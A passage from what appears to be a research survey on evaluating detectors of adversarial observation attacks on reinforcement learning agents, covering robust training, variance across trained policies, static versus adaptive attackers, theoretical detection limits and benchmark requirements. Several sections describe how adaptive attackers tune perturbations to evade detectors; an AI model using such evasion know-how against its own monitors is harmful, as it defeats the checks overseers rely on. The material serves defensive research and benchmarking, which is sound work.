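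All the agents in these tests were trained with DDQN. A different algorithm could change the curvature at clean observations. Robust training in particular often makes the policy smoother, which might reduce the gap between clean and attacked scores. Recalibrating the threshold for a new agent would restore the false-positive rate, but it wouldn't widen the gap again.

Detectors that use only observations or actions also depend on the agent, because they learn what is normal from its behaviour. If an engineer retrains a walking agent and its gait changes, the old detector may flag normal steps as attacks.

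### What robust training does to the test set

Robust training teaches an agent to behave well despite false observations. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) describes two common approaches. One trains the policy to respond similarly to similar observations. The other, called ATLA, alternates between training the agent and training an attacker against it.

Fewer attacks succeed against robustly trained agents. In the comparison by Xiong and colleagues, the ATLA ant kept an average of 81% of its clean return under the four attacks, compared with about 1% for the two ordinary ants without a defence. Robust training often lowers the clean return, however. The ATLA HalfCheetah had a clean return of 6,294, while the ordinary ones reached 8,069 and 9,790.

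Attacks may need larger perturbations to succeed against a robustly trained agent. In *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, a robustly trained Pong agent won every game 21–0 under five attacks with a perturbation budget of 0.01, all of which made an ordinary agent lose heavily. At 0.02, the robust agent lost heavily too. A study that counts only harmful attacks as positive cases would have almost none for this agent at 0.01. It would have to use larger perturbations, which are probably easier to detect.

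If a study counts only successful attacks as positives, each agent therefore gets a different test set. Suppose an attacker makes 500 small and 500 large perturbations against each of two agents. A made-up detector catches 40% of the small ones and 95% of the large ones, whichever agent it protects:

| | Ordinary agent | Robust agent |
|---|---|---|
| Small perturbations that succeed | 400 of 500 | 25 of 500 |
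| Large perturbations that succeed | 500 of 500 | 200 of 500 |
| Recall over successful attacks | 635 of 900 (71%) | 200 of 225 (89%) |
| Recall over all attacks | 675 of 1,000 (68%) | 675 of 1,000 (68%) |
| Successful attacks missed | 265 | 25 |

The detector appears to work much better on the robust agent, although it catches the same perturbations. A study that tested a new detector on a robust agent and an old one on an ordinary agent could report an 18-percentage-point improvement that came entirely from the difference between the agents.

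A robust agent can also make attacks harder to detect. If all perturbations have the same size, the attacks that succeed against a robust agent are probably those that arrive when it is almost undecided between two actions. A small shift in its action probabilities is then enough to change its choice, so the detector by Lin and colleagues would probably catch fewer of these attacks.

An agent that is robust to one kind of attack may not be robust to another. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests attacks that use an image-generating model. When one of these attacks disturbed a quarter of the steps in the Atari game RoadRunner, an ordinary agent's return fell from 13,500 to 160. Two robustly trained agents did better, with returns of 2,820 and 1,080, but these were still far below 13,500. In BankHeist, where the return without an attack was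 680, the ordinary agent scored 50 and the same two kinds of robust agent scored 80 and 66. Readers therefore learn little about the test set from the word "robust" unless the study also names the attack and its budget.

### Weak agents

An agent that performs badly without an attack is a poor test case, because an attack can't make it much worse and may even improve its performance. For example, if a badly trained lander tends to fire the wrong side engine, a perturbation that stops it from doing so improves the landing. This attack would count as a success if measured by changed actions, but as a failure if measured by return.

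More capable agents can also score higher under perturbation. The PPO walker tested by Xiong and colleagues had a return of 4,007 without an attack, or 3,980 with the defence on. Under the Q-function attack with the defence on, it reached 4,737. The denoiser's estimates may suit this policy better than the true readings, or the difference may be partly chance. Either way, the walker had not learned to walk as well as it could.

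Weak agents are easy to produce by accident. Broda-Milian and colleagues found that their continuous PPO agent tended to settle on never fully charging and discharging the battery, so it had no effect on the building. *SoK* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning in computer security, changed one training setting at a time and found that the agents' final performance differed drastically. Two of its variants were still improving after 2.5 million training steps. RoAd-RL also includes a weak PPO agent among its test cases.

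An agent's clean return is hard to interpret without other agents' returns to compare it with. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations* states that its agents' returns are similar to those of a widely used set of reference agents, which at least rules out severe undertraining.

### Why one policy is not enough

Training starts from random network weights and involves random choices, so two runs of the same program produce different policies. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) trained agents three times with the same method. Their average success rates under attack were nearly identical (94.6%, 95.1% and 94.6%), but their success rates in the worst attack setting were 72.5%, 75.8% and 84.2%. A 95% confidence interval for the average of these three worst-case rates is about 63% to 92%.

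Running more episodes with one policy does not remove this uncertainty. Mittag and colleagues point out that the steps and episodes of one policy share its behaviour and the detector fitted to it, so they are not independent evidence. With J policies and K episodes per policy, the standard error of an average detection rate is:

standard error = √(σ²(policy)/J + σ²(episode)/(J · K))

Suppose the detection rate varies with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between policies and 20 points between episodes of the same policy:

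| Test | Episodes in total | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One policy, 100 episodes | 100 | 5.4 points |
| One policy, 10,000 episodes | 10,000 | 5.0 points |
| Ten policies, 10 episodes each | 100 | 2.5 points |

Spreading the original 100 episodes over ten policies halves the error, while running a hundred times as many episodes with the single policy barely reduces it. A researcher who treated the single policy's 100 episodes as independent evidence about the training method would calculate an error of only 2 points. A researcher with one policy also cannot find out how much policies differ.

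How much detection performance varies between policies depends heavily on the detector, as shown by the intervals that Mittag and colleagues report for ten policies per task. On HalfCheetah, the kernel density detector averaged an AUROC of 0.769, with a 95% interval from 0.723 to 0.815. This implies a standard deviation of about 0.07 between policies, so a study with only one policy could easily have reported anything from 0.62 to 0.92. A detector that measures errors in predicting the robot's next state averaged 0.951, with a standard deviation of less than 0.01. The difference is probably because the kernel density detector learns which observations a particular policy tends to produce, while the prediction model learns how the robot moves, which is much the same for every policy. These figures are for faults, and the variation may be larger for attacks because an attacker computes each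 attack against the individual policy.

The number of policies also limits what a statistical test can show. Mittag and colleagues compare two detectors by taking the difference between their scores for each policy. If the detectors were equally good, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative, and the probability that all n differences have the same sign would be 2/2ⁿ, which is 25% for three policies, 6% for five and 3% for six. For a single task, the test therefore needs at least six policies to reach the usual 5% significance level, even if one detector scores higher for every policy.

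### What to report about the agent

A reader needs enough information to judge whether the agent was competent, how easily attacks fooled it, and whether the result would hold for another copy. A study should therefore report:

- the training algorithm, its settings, the length of training and the type of action
- any robust training, with the attack and the perturbation budget it used
- the clean return, next to a published or otherwise known reference value
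- the return under each attack without the detector, the share of attacks that succeeded and the length of the attacked episodes
- the number of independently trained policies, how the researchers selected them, and the detection rate for each one
- whether the researchers fitted the detector and its threshold separately for each policy

OOD-RL-Bench already requires some of this. Mittag and colleagues ask researchers to document the policy checkpoint (the saved copy of the trained network), the random seeds and the software versions. If other groups can download the checkpoint, they can test their own detectors on the same agent, which makes the results easier to compare. However, ten studies that use the same checkpoint still cover only one agent.

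## The choice of attack and attackers who know the detector

A detection rate holds only for the attacks tested. A detector that catches nearly all attacks of one kind may miss most attacks of another, even with the same agent and perturbation budget. The rate can fall further if the attacker knows the detector and adjusts the attack to avoid it.

### One defence under five attacks

Lin and colleagues' 2017 frame-prediction defence did well against the three attacks they tried, all of which compute a new perturbation for each observation. In *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Tekgul and colleagues rebuilt the defence for two DQN agents and tested it against the fast gradient sign method and four attacks that reuse a single perturbation for many observations. Of these four, OSFW computes the perturbation from the opening steps of each game,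 while UAP-S, UAP-O and OSFW(U) compute it before the game begins.

The table shows average returns over ten games. Pong returns range from −21, when the agent loses every point, to 21. The Freeway agent scored 34 with neither attack nor defence.

| Attack | Pong, no defence, ε = 0.01 | Pong, defended, 0.01 | Pong, defended, 0.02 | Pong, defended, 0.05 | Freeway, defended, 0.01 | Freeway, defended, 0.02 | Freeway, defended, 0.05 |
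|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 32.0 | 32.0 | 32.0 |
| Fast gradient sign | −21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 32.6 | 32.6 | 32.6 |
| OSFW | −20.0 | −19.7 | −19.7 | −20.0 | 24.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| UAP-S | −21.0 | 0.7 | 9.4 | 7.6 | 22.9 | 24.0 | 29.0 |
| UAP-O | −19.8 | 0.4 | 5.3 | −14.1 | 25.8 | 25.6 | 23.9 |
| OSFW(U) | −21.0 | −21.0 | −20.5 | −21.0 | 20.9 | 4.4 | 0.0 |

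At a budget of 0.01, the defence fully restored the Pong return under the fast gradient sign method, but under OSFW and OSFW(U) the return stayed at −19.7 and −21.0, about as bad as with no defence. Testing only the fast gradient sign method would have missed both failures.

The original defence might do better than these figures, because Tekgul and colleagues reimplemented it from scratch and used a single threshold of 0.01. Without detection rates, a return of −21.0 could mean that the detector missed the attack, or that it raised alarms and the agent then acted on poor forecasts. The drop from 34 to 32 in attack-free Freeway games suggests that the threshold caused some false alarms.

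### Attack ratio, budget and timing

The result can depend heavily on the attack budget. In Freeway, the defended agent scored 24.1 under OSFW with a budget of 0.01, but only 1.1 with a budget of 0.02. But a larger budget does not always help the attacker. Under UAP-S in Pong, the defended agent did better at 0.02 than at 0.01, perhaps because the larger perturbations were easier to detect.

The budget also affects how soon an alarm comes. *Reinforcement Learning with an Abrupt Model Change* (2023) cites a result for a running-sum detector that knows how the data behave before and after a change. Its delay is inversely proportional to the information that each new observation gives about the change. For rare false alarms, the delay is approximately:

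delay ≈ ln(average time between false alarms) / information per step

If the detector's input follows a normal distribution and the attack shifts its average by d standard deviations, the information per step is d²/2. With one false alarm per 10,000 steps, the detection delay is about 18 steps for a shift of one standard deviation and about 74 steps for a shift of half a standard deviation. Halving the attack budget therefore quadruples the delay if it also halves the shift.

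Guo and Huang varied the conditions of their backdoor tests in a similar way. PolicyGuard coped with triggers lasting 5 to 20 steps and with random perturbations of up to 0.2. Its performance fell significantly with larger perturbations, a drop that a test at 0.1 alone would have missed.

The attack ratio matters most for detectors that combine evidence from many steps. Suppose a detector averages its score over 100 steps, and the averages in clean runs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3. A false-positive rate of 1% then requires a threshold 0.7 above the clean mean. If an attack adds 2 points to the score of every step it disturbs and leaves the spread unchanged, the detection rate depends on the ratio as follows:

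| Attack ratio | Rise in the average score | Attacked windows caught |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0 | nearly 100% |
| 50% | 1.0 | 84% |
| 25% | 0.5 | 25% |
| 10% | 0.2 | 5% |

As Tekgul and colleagues point out for AD³, attacking less often usually does less harm. The detection rate at each attack ratio is therefore most useful next to the agent's return at the same ratio. A 5% detection rate is serious if attacking a tenth of the steps is enough to make the robot fall, but not if the attack leaves the agent's return unchanged.

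The timing of an attack can raise or lower the detection rate, because drift and warm-up periods make a detector more sensitive at some points in an episode than at others. Studies that always start the attack at the same step measure the detection rate at only one of these points.

Plotting the detection rate against each of these settings is more informative than reporting a single number because the attacker chooses the setting. In the example above, a study could truthfully report a detection rate of 84%, but the rate is only 5% for an attacker who can do enough harm at a ratio of 10%.

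### Static and adaptive attackers

A *static attacker*, such as the one in the 2017 study, does not take the detector into account. An *adaptive attacker* knows the detector and uses that knowledge, for example to choose perturbations that mislead the agent and keep the detector score low.

A static test gives an upper bound on security because an adaptive attacker, who knows the detector, can use every static attack as well as others. If the lowest detection rate across five static attacks is 90%, an adaptive attacker can hold the rate to 90% or less, and possibly to almost nothing. An adaptive test also gives only an upper bound, because the researchers may not have found the best way to evade the detector.

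Kazari, Shereen and Dán, in *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the same reason for testing their detector against an attacker with perfect knowledge of it. They study teams of agents that share a reward, such as units in the video game StarCraft II. The attacker takes over the actions of one agent, and its teammates have to notice. Each teammate predicts the probabilities of the agent's possible actions and computes a normality score:

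score = ln(probability of the action taken / probability of the most likely action)

The score is 0 when the agent does what its teammates consider most likely, and falls as its actions become more surprising. A teammate raises an alarm if the average score over a window of recent steps drops below a threshold. The detector had an AUROC of 0.873 to 1 against two static attacks in four scenarios.

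For the adaptive test, Kazari and colleagues trained an attacker to minimize the team's reward while keeping the expected score above the threshold. They also proved that the best solution to a simplified version of this problem does at least as much harm as any attack that meets the original condition. Solving the simplified version therefore gives an upper limit on the harm from such attacks, which detection rates do not provide. The limit holds only if training finds the best solution; if it finds a weaker attack, the detector will look safer than it is. The condition also concerns only the expected score, so an attack that meets it may still raise an alarm in some runs.

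In the abstract of *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2025) report an AUROC of over 0.95 in every environment for their continuous-action detector, but only against "the most impactful attacks". Strong attacks are usually the most important to catch, but they may also be the easiest, so this result is weak evidence of how well the detector catches milder ones.

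This detector also raises an alarm if an agent's behaviour is too normal. It predicts a multidimensional bell curve for each action, which gives an action of d numbers an average normality score of −d/2. For a robot with six torques, that average is −3. An attacker who always chose the most likely action would score 0, and a detector that flags only low scores would miss the attack. Kazari and colleagues use a running sum that responds to deviations above or below the average.

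### A detector tested both ways

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen tested their curvature detector against static and adaptive attacks at the same false-positive rate, so the difference in detection rates shows the effect of adapting the attack to the detector. The detector estimates how sharply the policy's loss curves by comparing the loss with a straight-line forecast. This estimate needs only one gradient and two evaluations of the policy, whereas a complete description of the curvature would need a table with almost 800 million entries for an agent that receives 28,224 numbers.

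The loss should curve downward less at false observations than at clean ones because of how attackers find them. Suppose the attacker's search ends at a local minimum of the loss for a wrong action plus a penalty for distance from the true observation. The loss cannot curve sharply downward there, because a further small step would then have lowered the total. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen prove that if the curvature of the penalty is at most c, the curvature of the loss at such a point is at least −c in every direction. Clean observations have no such limit, because training adjusts the network's weights and not the observations. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen acknowledge that real attacks do not always end at a local minimum, but the scores in their experiments followed the predicted pattern.

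The detector was calibrated on an attack-free run, with its threshold set for a false-positive rate of 1%. At 15 decisions per second, that is about one false alarm every seven seconds.

The table gives true-positive rates at this setting for six static attacks on agents in seven Atari games. The last column is for a comparison method from image classification, which measures how the network's output changes when noise is added to the image.

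| Static attack | Curvature detector, average | Curvature detector, lowest game | Image-classification method, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 99.8% | 99.4% | 61.9% |
| Iterative with momentum | 98.3% | 91.0% | 68.5% |
| Nesterov momentum | 96.4% | 86.5% | 71.2% |
| DeepFool | 92.9% | 86.0% | 43.5% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 85.5% | 71.3% | 3.6% |
| Elastic net | 80.0% | 68.7% | 10.1% |

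The detection method from image classification would look mediocre in a study that used only the fast gradient sign method and useless in one that used only Carlini and Wagner's attack. The curvature detector's performance varies less between attacks, but it still misses about one in 500 perturbations from the fast gradient sign method and one in five from the elastic net attack.

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen then tried two kinds of adaptive attack. One kind makes the policy's output resemble its output for a clean observation that calls for a different action. In six games, this attack cut the detection rate of the image-classification method to at most 1.6%, while the curvature detector caught 86% to 99% of the perturbations. In Seaquest and Boxing, the curvature detector caught more of these perturbations than of Carlini and Wagner's static perturbations. An attack designed to avoid detection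 can therefore be a weaker test than a static attack, so one failed attempt at evasion does not prove that a detector is secure.

The other adaptive attack modifies Carlini and Wagner's method to take the curvature score into account, and was much more effective:

| Game | Static Carlini and Wagner attack | Adaptive version |
|---|---|---|
| Riverraid | 91.0% | 65.0% |
| RoadRunner | 98.8% | 84.9% |
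| Alien | 94.5% | 44.5% |
| Seaquest | 72.3% | 38.1% |
| Boxing | 85.6% | 71.0% |
| Pong | 85.0% | 71.2% |
| Robotank | 71.3% | 65.7% |
| **Average** | **85.5%** | **62.9%** |

The share of missed perturbations rose from 14.5% to 37.1% on average. The static results also did not predict which agents would be hardest to protect. The detector caught far more static perturbations in Alien than in Robotank, but far fewer adaptive ones.

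These results are good for an adaptive test, since many detectors for image classifiers have failed almost completely in such tests. But they depend on how well the researchers searched for a strong attack. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen also tried a mathematically smoother version of the attack, which performed significantly worse, and the detector would have looked stronger if they had tested only that version. They considered only settings in which the attack kept at least 90% of its impact on the agent. An attacker willing to give up 30% might evade the detector more often, so a curve of the detection rate against the remaining impact would have been more informative than a single cut-off.

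### The limit for any detector

No detector can separate clean and attacked data better than the difference between them allows. The *total variation distance* measures this difference on a scale from 0, when the two kinds of data follow the same probabilities, to 1, when they never overlap. For any detector:

true-positive rate − false-positive rate ≤ total variation distance

A detector divides all possible data into a set that raises an alarm and a set that does not. The true-positive rate is the probability that attacked data fall into the alarm set, and the false-positive rate is the same probability for clean data. The total variation distance is, by definition, the largest gap between these two probabilities over all possible sets, so no detector's true-positive rate can exceed its false-positive rate by more than this distance.

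Suppose a sensor reading is low, medium or high in 50%, 30% and 20% of clean steps, and in 40%, 30% and 30% of attacked steps. The total variation distance between the two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences, or (0.10 + 0 + 0.10)/2 = 0.10. With a false-positive rate of 1%, a detector that judges single readings can catch at most 11% of the attacked steps. Its AUROC is at most 1 − (1 − 0.10)²/2, or 0.595.

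A real detector may fall well short of this limit. In the example, flagging every high reading reaches the limit, with a true-positive rate of 30% and a false-positive rate of 20%. The detector could lower its false-positive rate to 1% by flagging a random one in 20 of the high readings, but it would then catch only 1.5% of the attacked steps.

The limit applies to the data the detector receives, so more data can raise it. If the distance is 0.001 per step, a verdict on a single step is almost useless, but over 500 independent steps the distance can grow to as much as 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.39. An additional sensor that the attacker cannot alter can also raise the limit.

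Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, studied attacks that stay close to the limit of what statistical tests can detect.

Researchers seldom know the distance for a real agent, because calculating it requires the exact probabilities of both clean and attacked data. But a detector's detection and false alarm rates give a minimum. In Seaquest, the curvature detector caught 38.1% of the adaptive perturbations with 1% false alarms, so if these rates are accurate, the distance is at least 0.37. It may be much larger, in which case another detector could do better, so poor results from one detector never show that an attack is undetectable.

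### Detecting fabricated sensor readings

Researchers have proved when a particular detector will succeed against one kind of attack, the *man-in-the-middle attack*. The attacker sits between the agent and the system it controls, and replaces the sensor readings with fabricated ones that suggest normal operation while steering the real system elsewhere. In *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Rani and Franceschetti assume that the attacker fabricates these readings using an imperfect model of the system, learned by watching it.

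Their detector uses the agent's own value estimates. By the Bellman equation, the value of an action should equal the expected reward plus the value of the next state, multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The *Bellman deviation* is the gap between the two sides at one step:

deviation = estimated value of the action − reward − γ · estimated value of the next state

If the agent values an action at 8, receives a reward of 5 and reaches a state it values at 7, the deviation with γ = 0.4 is 8 − 5 − 0.4 × 7 = 0.2. Single deviations vary by chance, so the detector averages them for each state-action pair. It leaves out pairs with too few visits and raises an alarm if the largest remaining average exceeds (1 + γ) times the agent's maximum error in estimating values.

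If the agent knows the system sufficiently better than the attacker does, the probability that the detector catches an attack approaches 1 and the probability of a false alarm approaches 0 as the number of observations grows. This guarantee requires that the attacker's mistakes about the system shift the expected reward plus discounted future value by more than 2(1 + γ) times the agent's maximum error. The shift must be this large for every combination of state and action, since the agent may never visit the combinations with larger shifts.

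With γ = 0.4 and a maximum error of 0.1, the threshold is 0.14. The averages can reach 0.14 without an attack, and under attack they can fall 0.14 below the shift, so the two ranges are separate only if the shift exceeds 0.28. An intermittent attack reduces the average shift in proportion to the attack ratio, so the shift has to exceed 0.56 at a ratio of 50% and 2.8 at 10%.

Rani and Franceschetti also show that the training time an agent needs to keep its advantage grows roughly in proportion to the time the attacker spends watching the system. They checked this on a simulated random walk with 11 positions and three actions, running 1,000 trials for each combination of the two times. As the theory predicts, a straight line separated the combinations with high detection rates from those with low ones.

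The guarantee does not yet cover most agents in detection studies. It requires a finite number of states and many visits to each relevant combination of state and action, but a walking robot with continuous readings almost never returns to exactly the same state. It also does not limit how long the alarm can take, so the attacker could do serious harm before the averages settle.

If the attacker's model is perfect, the fabricated readings follow the same probabilities as real ones, and no detector that relies on these readings can do better than chance. The shift can also be zero when the model is wrong, if its errors cancel out in the expected value. The Bellman detector cannot reliably catch such an attack, but a detector that checks how often each state follows another still might.

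## What a shared benchmark requires

Existing test suites measure how well control agents withstand attacks, but they do not score alarms. Other suites score detectors only on how well they notice faults and unfamiliar conditions, without any computed attacks. A benchmark for attack detection would have to include computed attacks and score the detectors' alarms.

*RoAd-RL* attacks agents that read a short list of numbers, while *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) attacks agents that act on camera images. *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* and *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, 2021) both cover faults and changed physics. Nasvytis and colleagues added disturbances that persist over time, and OOD-RL-Bench (Mittag and colleagues) added clean runs from the same seed.

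| Benchmark | Tasks | Disturbances | Detection metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RoAd-RL* | Lunar lander, highway driving | Three attacks | None |
| Zhang and colleagues | 20 robot-arm and motion tasks | Five attack objectives, six timings | None |
| *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* | Seven simulated control tasks | Four sensor faults, four changes to the physics | AUROC, delay, false-positive rate |
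| Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro | Cart-pole, pendulum, Pong | Altered physics, degraded images | AUROC |
| Nasvytis and colleagues | Cart-pole, two-part arm, reaching arm, artificial series | Noise that becomes correlated over time | AUROC, delay |

### Attack benchmarks without alarms

The *RoAd-RL* library lets researchers combine any agent, attack and defence. The published test covers six agents, four attack conditions (three attacks and no attack) and eight defence conditions (seven defences and no defence), which gives 6 × 4 × 8 = 192 combinations. Each combination runs for 120 episodes at each of five budgets from 0 to 0.05, for a total of 115,200 episodes. The main measure is the area under the curve of return against budget, divided by the same area for the undisturbed agent. A value of 1 means no return was lost.

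One of the seven defences is a detector, which replaces suspicious observations with the most recent clean one. But every defence in the library takes in an observation and returns only an observation. The detector's alarms therefore never reach the evaluation code, so users can't calculate its recall or false-positive rate from the output.

The results for the DQN lander show why those rates are needed:

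| Attack | No defence | Detector on |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 0.79 | −2.02 |
| Iterative | 0.85 | −2.02 |
| Two most influential readings only | 0.92 | −2.03 |

The detector did far more harm than the attacks, and the harm was almost the same whichever attack was running, so it was probably replacing true readings after false alarms. A falling lander's readings soon differ from its earlier ones, so such a detector could keep substituting an outdated position. A record of the alarms would show whether this happened, and to provide one, the library would only need to let each defence return its score along with the observation.

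The PPO driving agent is also unsuitable for testing detectors, because it scored exactly 1.000 under every attack with every defence in the results table. It may hardly react to its observations, in which case no attack on its sensors could change its driving much.

Zhang and colleagues test four agents from the Dreamer family, which learn a *world model* of how their surroundings respond to their actions. The attacks have five objectives: shifting the agent's actions, making them more random, lowering its value estimate, displacing its internal state, and widening the gap between the state it predicted and the state it infers from the image. Across 80 combinations of agent and task, lowering the value estimate did the most damage in 32 cases, making actions more random in 28, and shifting the actions directly in only 12. A benchmark that attacked only the agent's choice of action would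 often miss the most harmful attack.

They also varied the timing. The table shows the share of the maximum score that one agent, R2-Dreamer, kept on four tasks, averaged over the five objectives and over budgets from 0 to 0.12:

| Attacked images | Attack ratio | Score kept |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.52 |
| First half of the episode | 50% | 0.71 |
| Every second image | 50% | 0.74 |
| Second half of the episode | 50% | 0.78 |
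| Every fourth image | 25% | 0.93 |
| Every sixth image | 17% | 0.95 |

Attacking every fourth image did no more harm than adding random noise to every image, which left the score at 0.91. Failing to detect such sparse attacks on this agent therefore matters little.

The defences in this benchmark are image filters, which do not flag attacks, but a detection benchmark could copy its adaptive test. The test measures how much of the lost score a filter recovers when the attacker ignores the filter (a static attack) and when the attacker computes the perturbation through it. The difference between the two recoveries is the *adaptive gap*. JPEG compression and median filtering recovered the most against static attacks, but they also had larger adaptive gaps than added noise.

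The gap between predicted and inferred states would be a natural detector score because it measures how unexpected each image is. Widening that gap was the most damaging attack objective in only four of the 80 cases, so an attacker would usually sacrifice little damage by choosing a different objective.

### Detection benchmarks without attacks

*Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* provides 10,000 clean runs for each task and 1,000 disturbed runs for each combination of task and disturbance. The disturbances include dead, noisy and slowly drifting sensors, wind, and altered gravity. Averaged over four detectors, the AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.96 for sensor faults, depending on the task, and between 0.77 and 0.83 for changes to the physics. Detectors that forecast further ahead were better at detecting slow sensor drift but worse at detecting dead sensors, so a benchmark with only one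 of these faults would have favoured one design.

The false-positive rates were between 9% and 18% of clean steps, which the study describes as far too high for practical use. These rates also make the short detection delays of five to seven steps less impressive, because a detector that raised alarms at random on 10% of steps would take ten steps on average to raise its first one. Each task also had only one trained policy.

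Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro changed gravity, masses, lengths and forces in two balancing tasks, where the largest changes were often tenfold or more, and degraded the images in Pong. They kept only settings in which the trained agent failed. *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* instead excluded disturbances that made the agent fail almost at once. Two detectors could therefore get very different scores on "altered gravity" because one was tested on a mild change and the other on an extreme one.

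Choosing test settings by whether the agent failed also meant that the detectors were tested on different settings. All three detectors measure the uncertainty of the agent's own network, but each requires a differently built network, which may fail under different conditions. In the cart-pole results, one detector was tested at a gravity of 49, another at 78.4 and the third at 98. The only altered setting that two detectors shared was a longer pole.

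The main tables give the best of several trials. For one detector under high gravity, they list an AUROC of 0.992, but its five trials averaged 0.824 and the lowest was 0.693. Reporting the maximum favors detectors whose scores vary more between trials. If scores are normally distributed, the best of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so a detector with a standard deviation of 0.11 gains about 0.13, while one with a standard deviation of 0.01 gains about 0.01.

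Nasvytis and colleagues built a test that earlier detectors mostly failed. Noise is present throughout the episode, and at a random step it becomes correlated over time while its size stays the same. Each new noise value then depends on an earlier one, for example:

Y(t) = φ · Y(t−1) + ε(t)

Here ε is fresh random noise and φ sets how much of the previous value carries over. One version adds the noise to the observation, another adds it to the simulated state, and a third is an artificial series with no task.

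PEDM, the detector based on several prediction models, averaged an AUROC of 0.59 when the noise was in the observations, 0.57 when it was in the state and 0.51 on the artificial series. It had scored between 0.90 and 1.00 on older cart-pole tests with severe disturbances. PEDM checks one transition at a time, and a single noisy transition looks much the same whether or not the noise is correlated.

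Their own detector, DEXTER, examines the last ten steps together. For each reading, it calculates statistics such as the number of peaks and the correlation between successive values, then passes these statistics to an *isolation forest*, a set of random decision trees in which unusual data end up alone after a few splits. DEXTER had the highest AUROC in 30 of the 32 new settings. A version that adds up the scores over time took 23 steps on average to detect one type of light noise in cart-pole, while PEDM took 139 using the same rule.

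The detectors' ranking depends on which disturbances are used to test them. PEDM was still better than DEXTER at detecting most severe disturbances of the older kind. When Mittag and colleagues tested both on four disturbances in six tasks, PEDM averaged 0.917 and DEXTER 0.905.

The low AUROCs in the study by Nasvytis and colleagues may still overstate how well the detectors work. They report the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC, so no detector can score below 0.5. If a useless detector's AUROC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, its average reported score would be 0.58, close to PEDM's results. An operator also has to know in advance whether a high or a low score means danger, so a benchmark should specify this before the test.

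### A specification

The requirements below apply to any benchmark that ranks detectors of observation attacks:

| Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|
| Published agents, with at least ten trained copies per task | A detector may do well on one copy by luck |
| A fixed list of attacks, budgets and attack ratios | Researchers could otherwise choose the conditions that suit their detector |
| Live attacks, each with a clean run from the same seed | The agent's reaction is part of the attack, and drift is not |
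| A log of each attack's effect on action and return | Readers can apply any definition of a failed attack afterwards |
| Separate clean runs for fitting, calibration and testing | A threshold set on the test data would look better than it is |
| Step and episode results from the same scores | Replacing a reading and stopping a robot require different verdicts |
| Detection rates at a fixed false-positive rate | A looser threshold catches more attacks with any detector |
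| Detection delay | An alarm after the crash is useless |
| Return with the response to alarms switched on | The response can do more harm than the attack |
| A simple baseline detector | A high score may only mean that the test is easy |
| An adaptive test | Attackers may know the detector |
| Intervals calculated over trained copies | Episodes of one copy are not independent evidence |

**Attacks.** Five attacks would make a reasonable core: the fast gradient sign method, an iterative version of it, an optimisation attack that seeks very small changes, one perturbation reused for many observations, and an attack on the value estimate. Detectors that handled the fast gradient sign method well have struggled with optimisation attacks and reused perturbations. Before testing any detector, the organisers would choose three perturbation budgets per task that reduce the agent's return by, say,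 10%, 50% and 90%, and publish each budget in sensor units too. Five attacks, three budgets and two attack ratios (10% and 50%) make 30 settings per task. Attacks should start at varying steps, since the image-based agents lost more when the attack came early.

A shared benchmark needs a log that records, for every step, the true observation, the false one, the agent's action on each, and whether the attacker was active. For every episode, the log also needs the return with and without the attack. A reader who considers an attack successful only if it changed the action can then drop the attacked steps where the action stayed the same and recalculate recall. For the walker, the log takes about 50 numbers per step, or 200 kilobytes per 1,000-step episode. Image-based tasks need far more space, so their logs could store only the seeds and perturbations and let users regenerate the rest.

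A shared benchmark requires two rounds of runs. In the first, the detector's alarms have no effect on the agent, so the static attacks are identical for every detector, and the organisers can run them once and publish the recordings. In the second, the agent responds to the alarms, and researchers measure the return. Each detector needs new runs for this round.

In OOD-RL-Bench, detectors receive only the states, actions and rewards recorded during a run. This would exclude the 2017 detector, which needs the agent's action probabilities, and the curvature detector, which needs gradients. Publishing the trained networks makes it possible to include both, provided that each study states what information its detector uses.

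**Calibration.** Mittag and colleagues use 30 clean episodes to fit each detector, 20 to learn how its score normally changes over an episode, 20 to set the threshold and 20 for testing, with separate seeds for each set. This is enough to set a threshold per step, but a false-positive rate of 1% per episode requires about 100 calibration episodes per policy. The benchmark also needs enough clean test episodes to check that rate. With ten policies and 100 test episodes each, a true rate of 1% would produce about ten false alarms, though the number could range from 4 to 17 by chance.

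A single network that predicts the next observation would be a demanding baseline. It reached an AUROC of 0.911 in tests by Mittag and colleagues, only 0.006 below PEDM. They also found that PEDM takes 222 microseconds of computing time per step, while their own detector takes 1.7. Both are fast enough for the walker's 8-millisecond steps, but an image-based detector might not be.

### A report card for an invented detector

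The card below shows two of the 30 settings and an adaptive test for a made-up detector that predicts the lander's next observation. The evaluation used ten DQN agents, and the attacker disturbed half the steps. The thresholds were set for false-positive rates of 1% per step and 1% per episode, and the measured rates were 1.1% and 1.3%. After an alarm, the agent acts on the predicted observation, which lowered the average return in clean runs from 240 to 236. Brackets give 95% intervals over the ten agents.

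| | Fast gradient sign | Reused perturbation | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return, alarms ignored | −40 | −90 | −10 |
| Return, response on | 195 | 160 | 25 |
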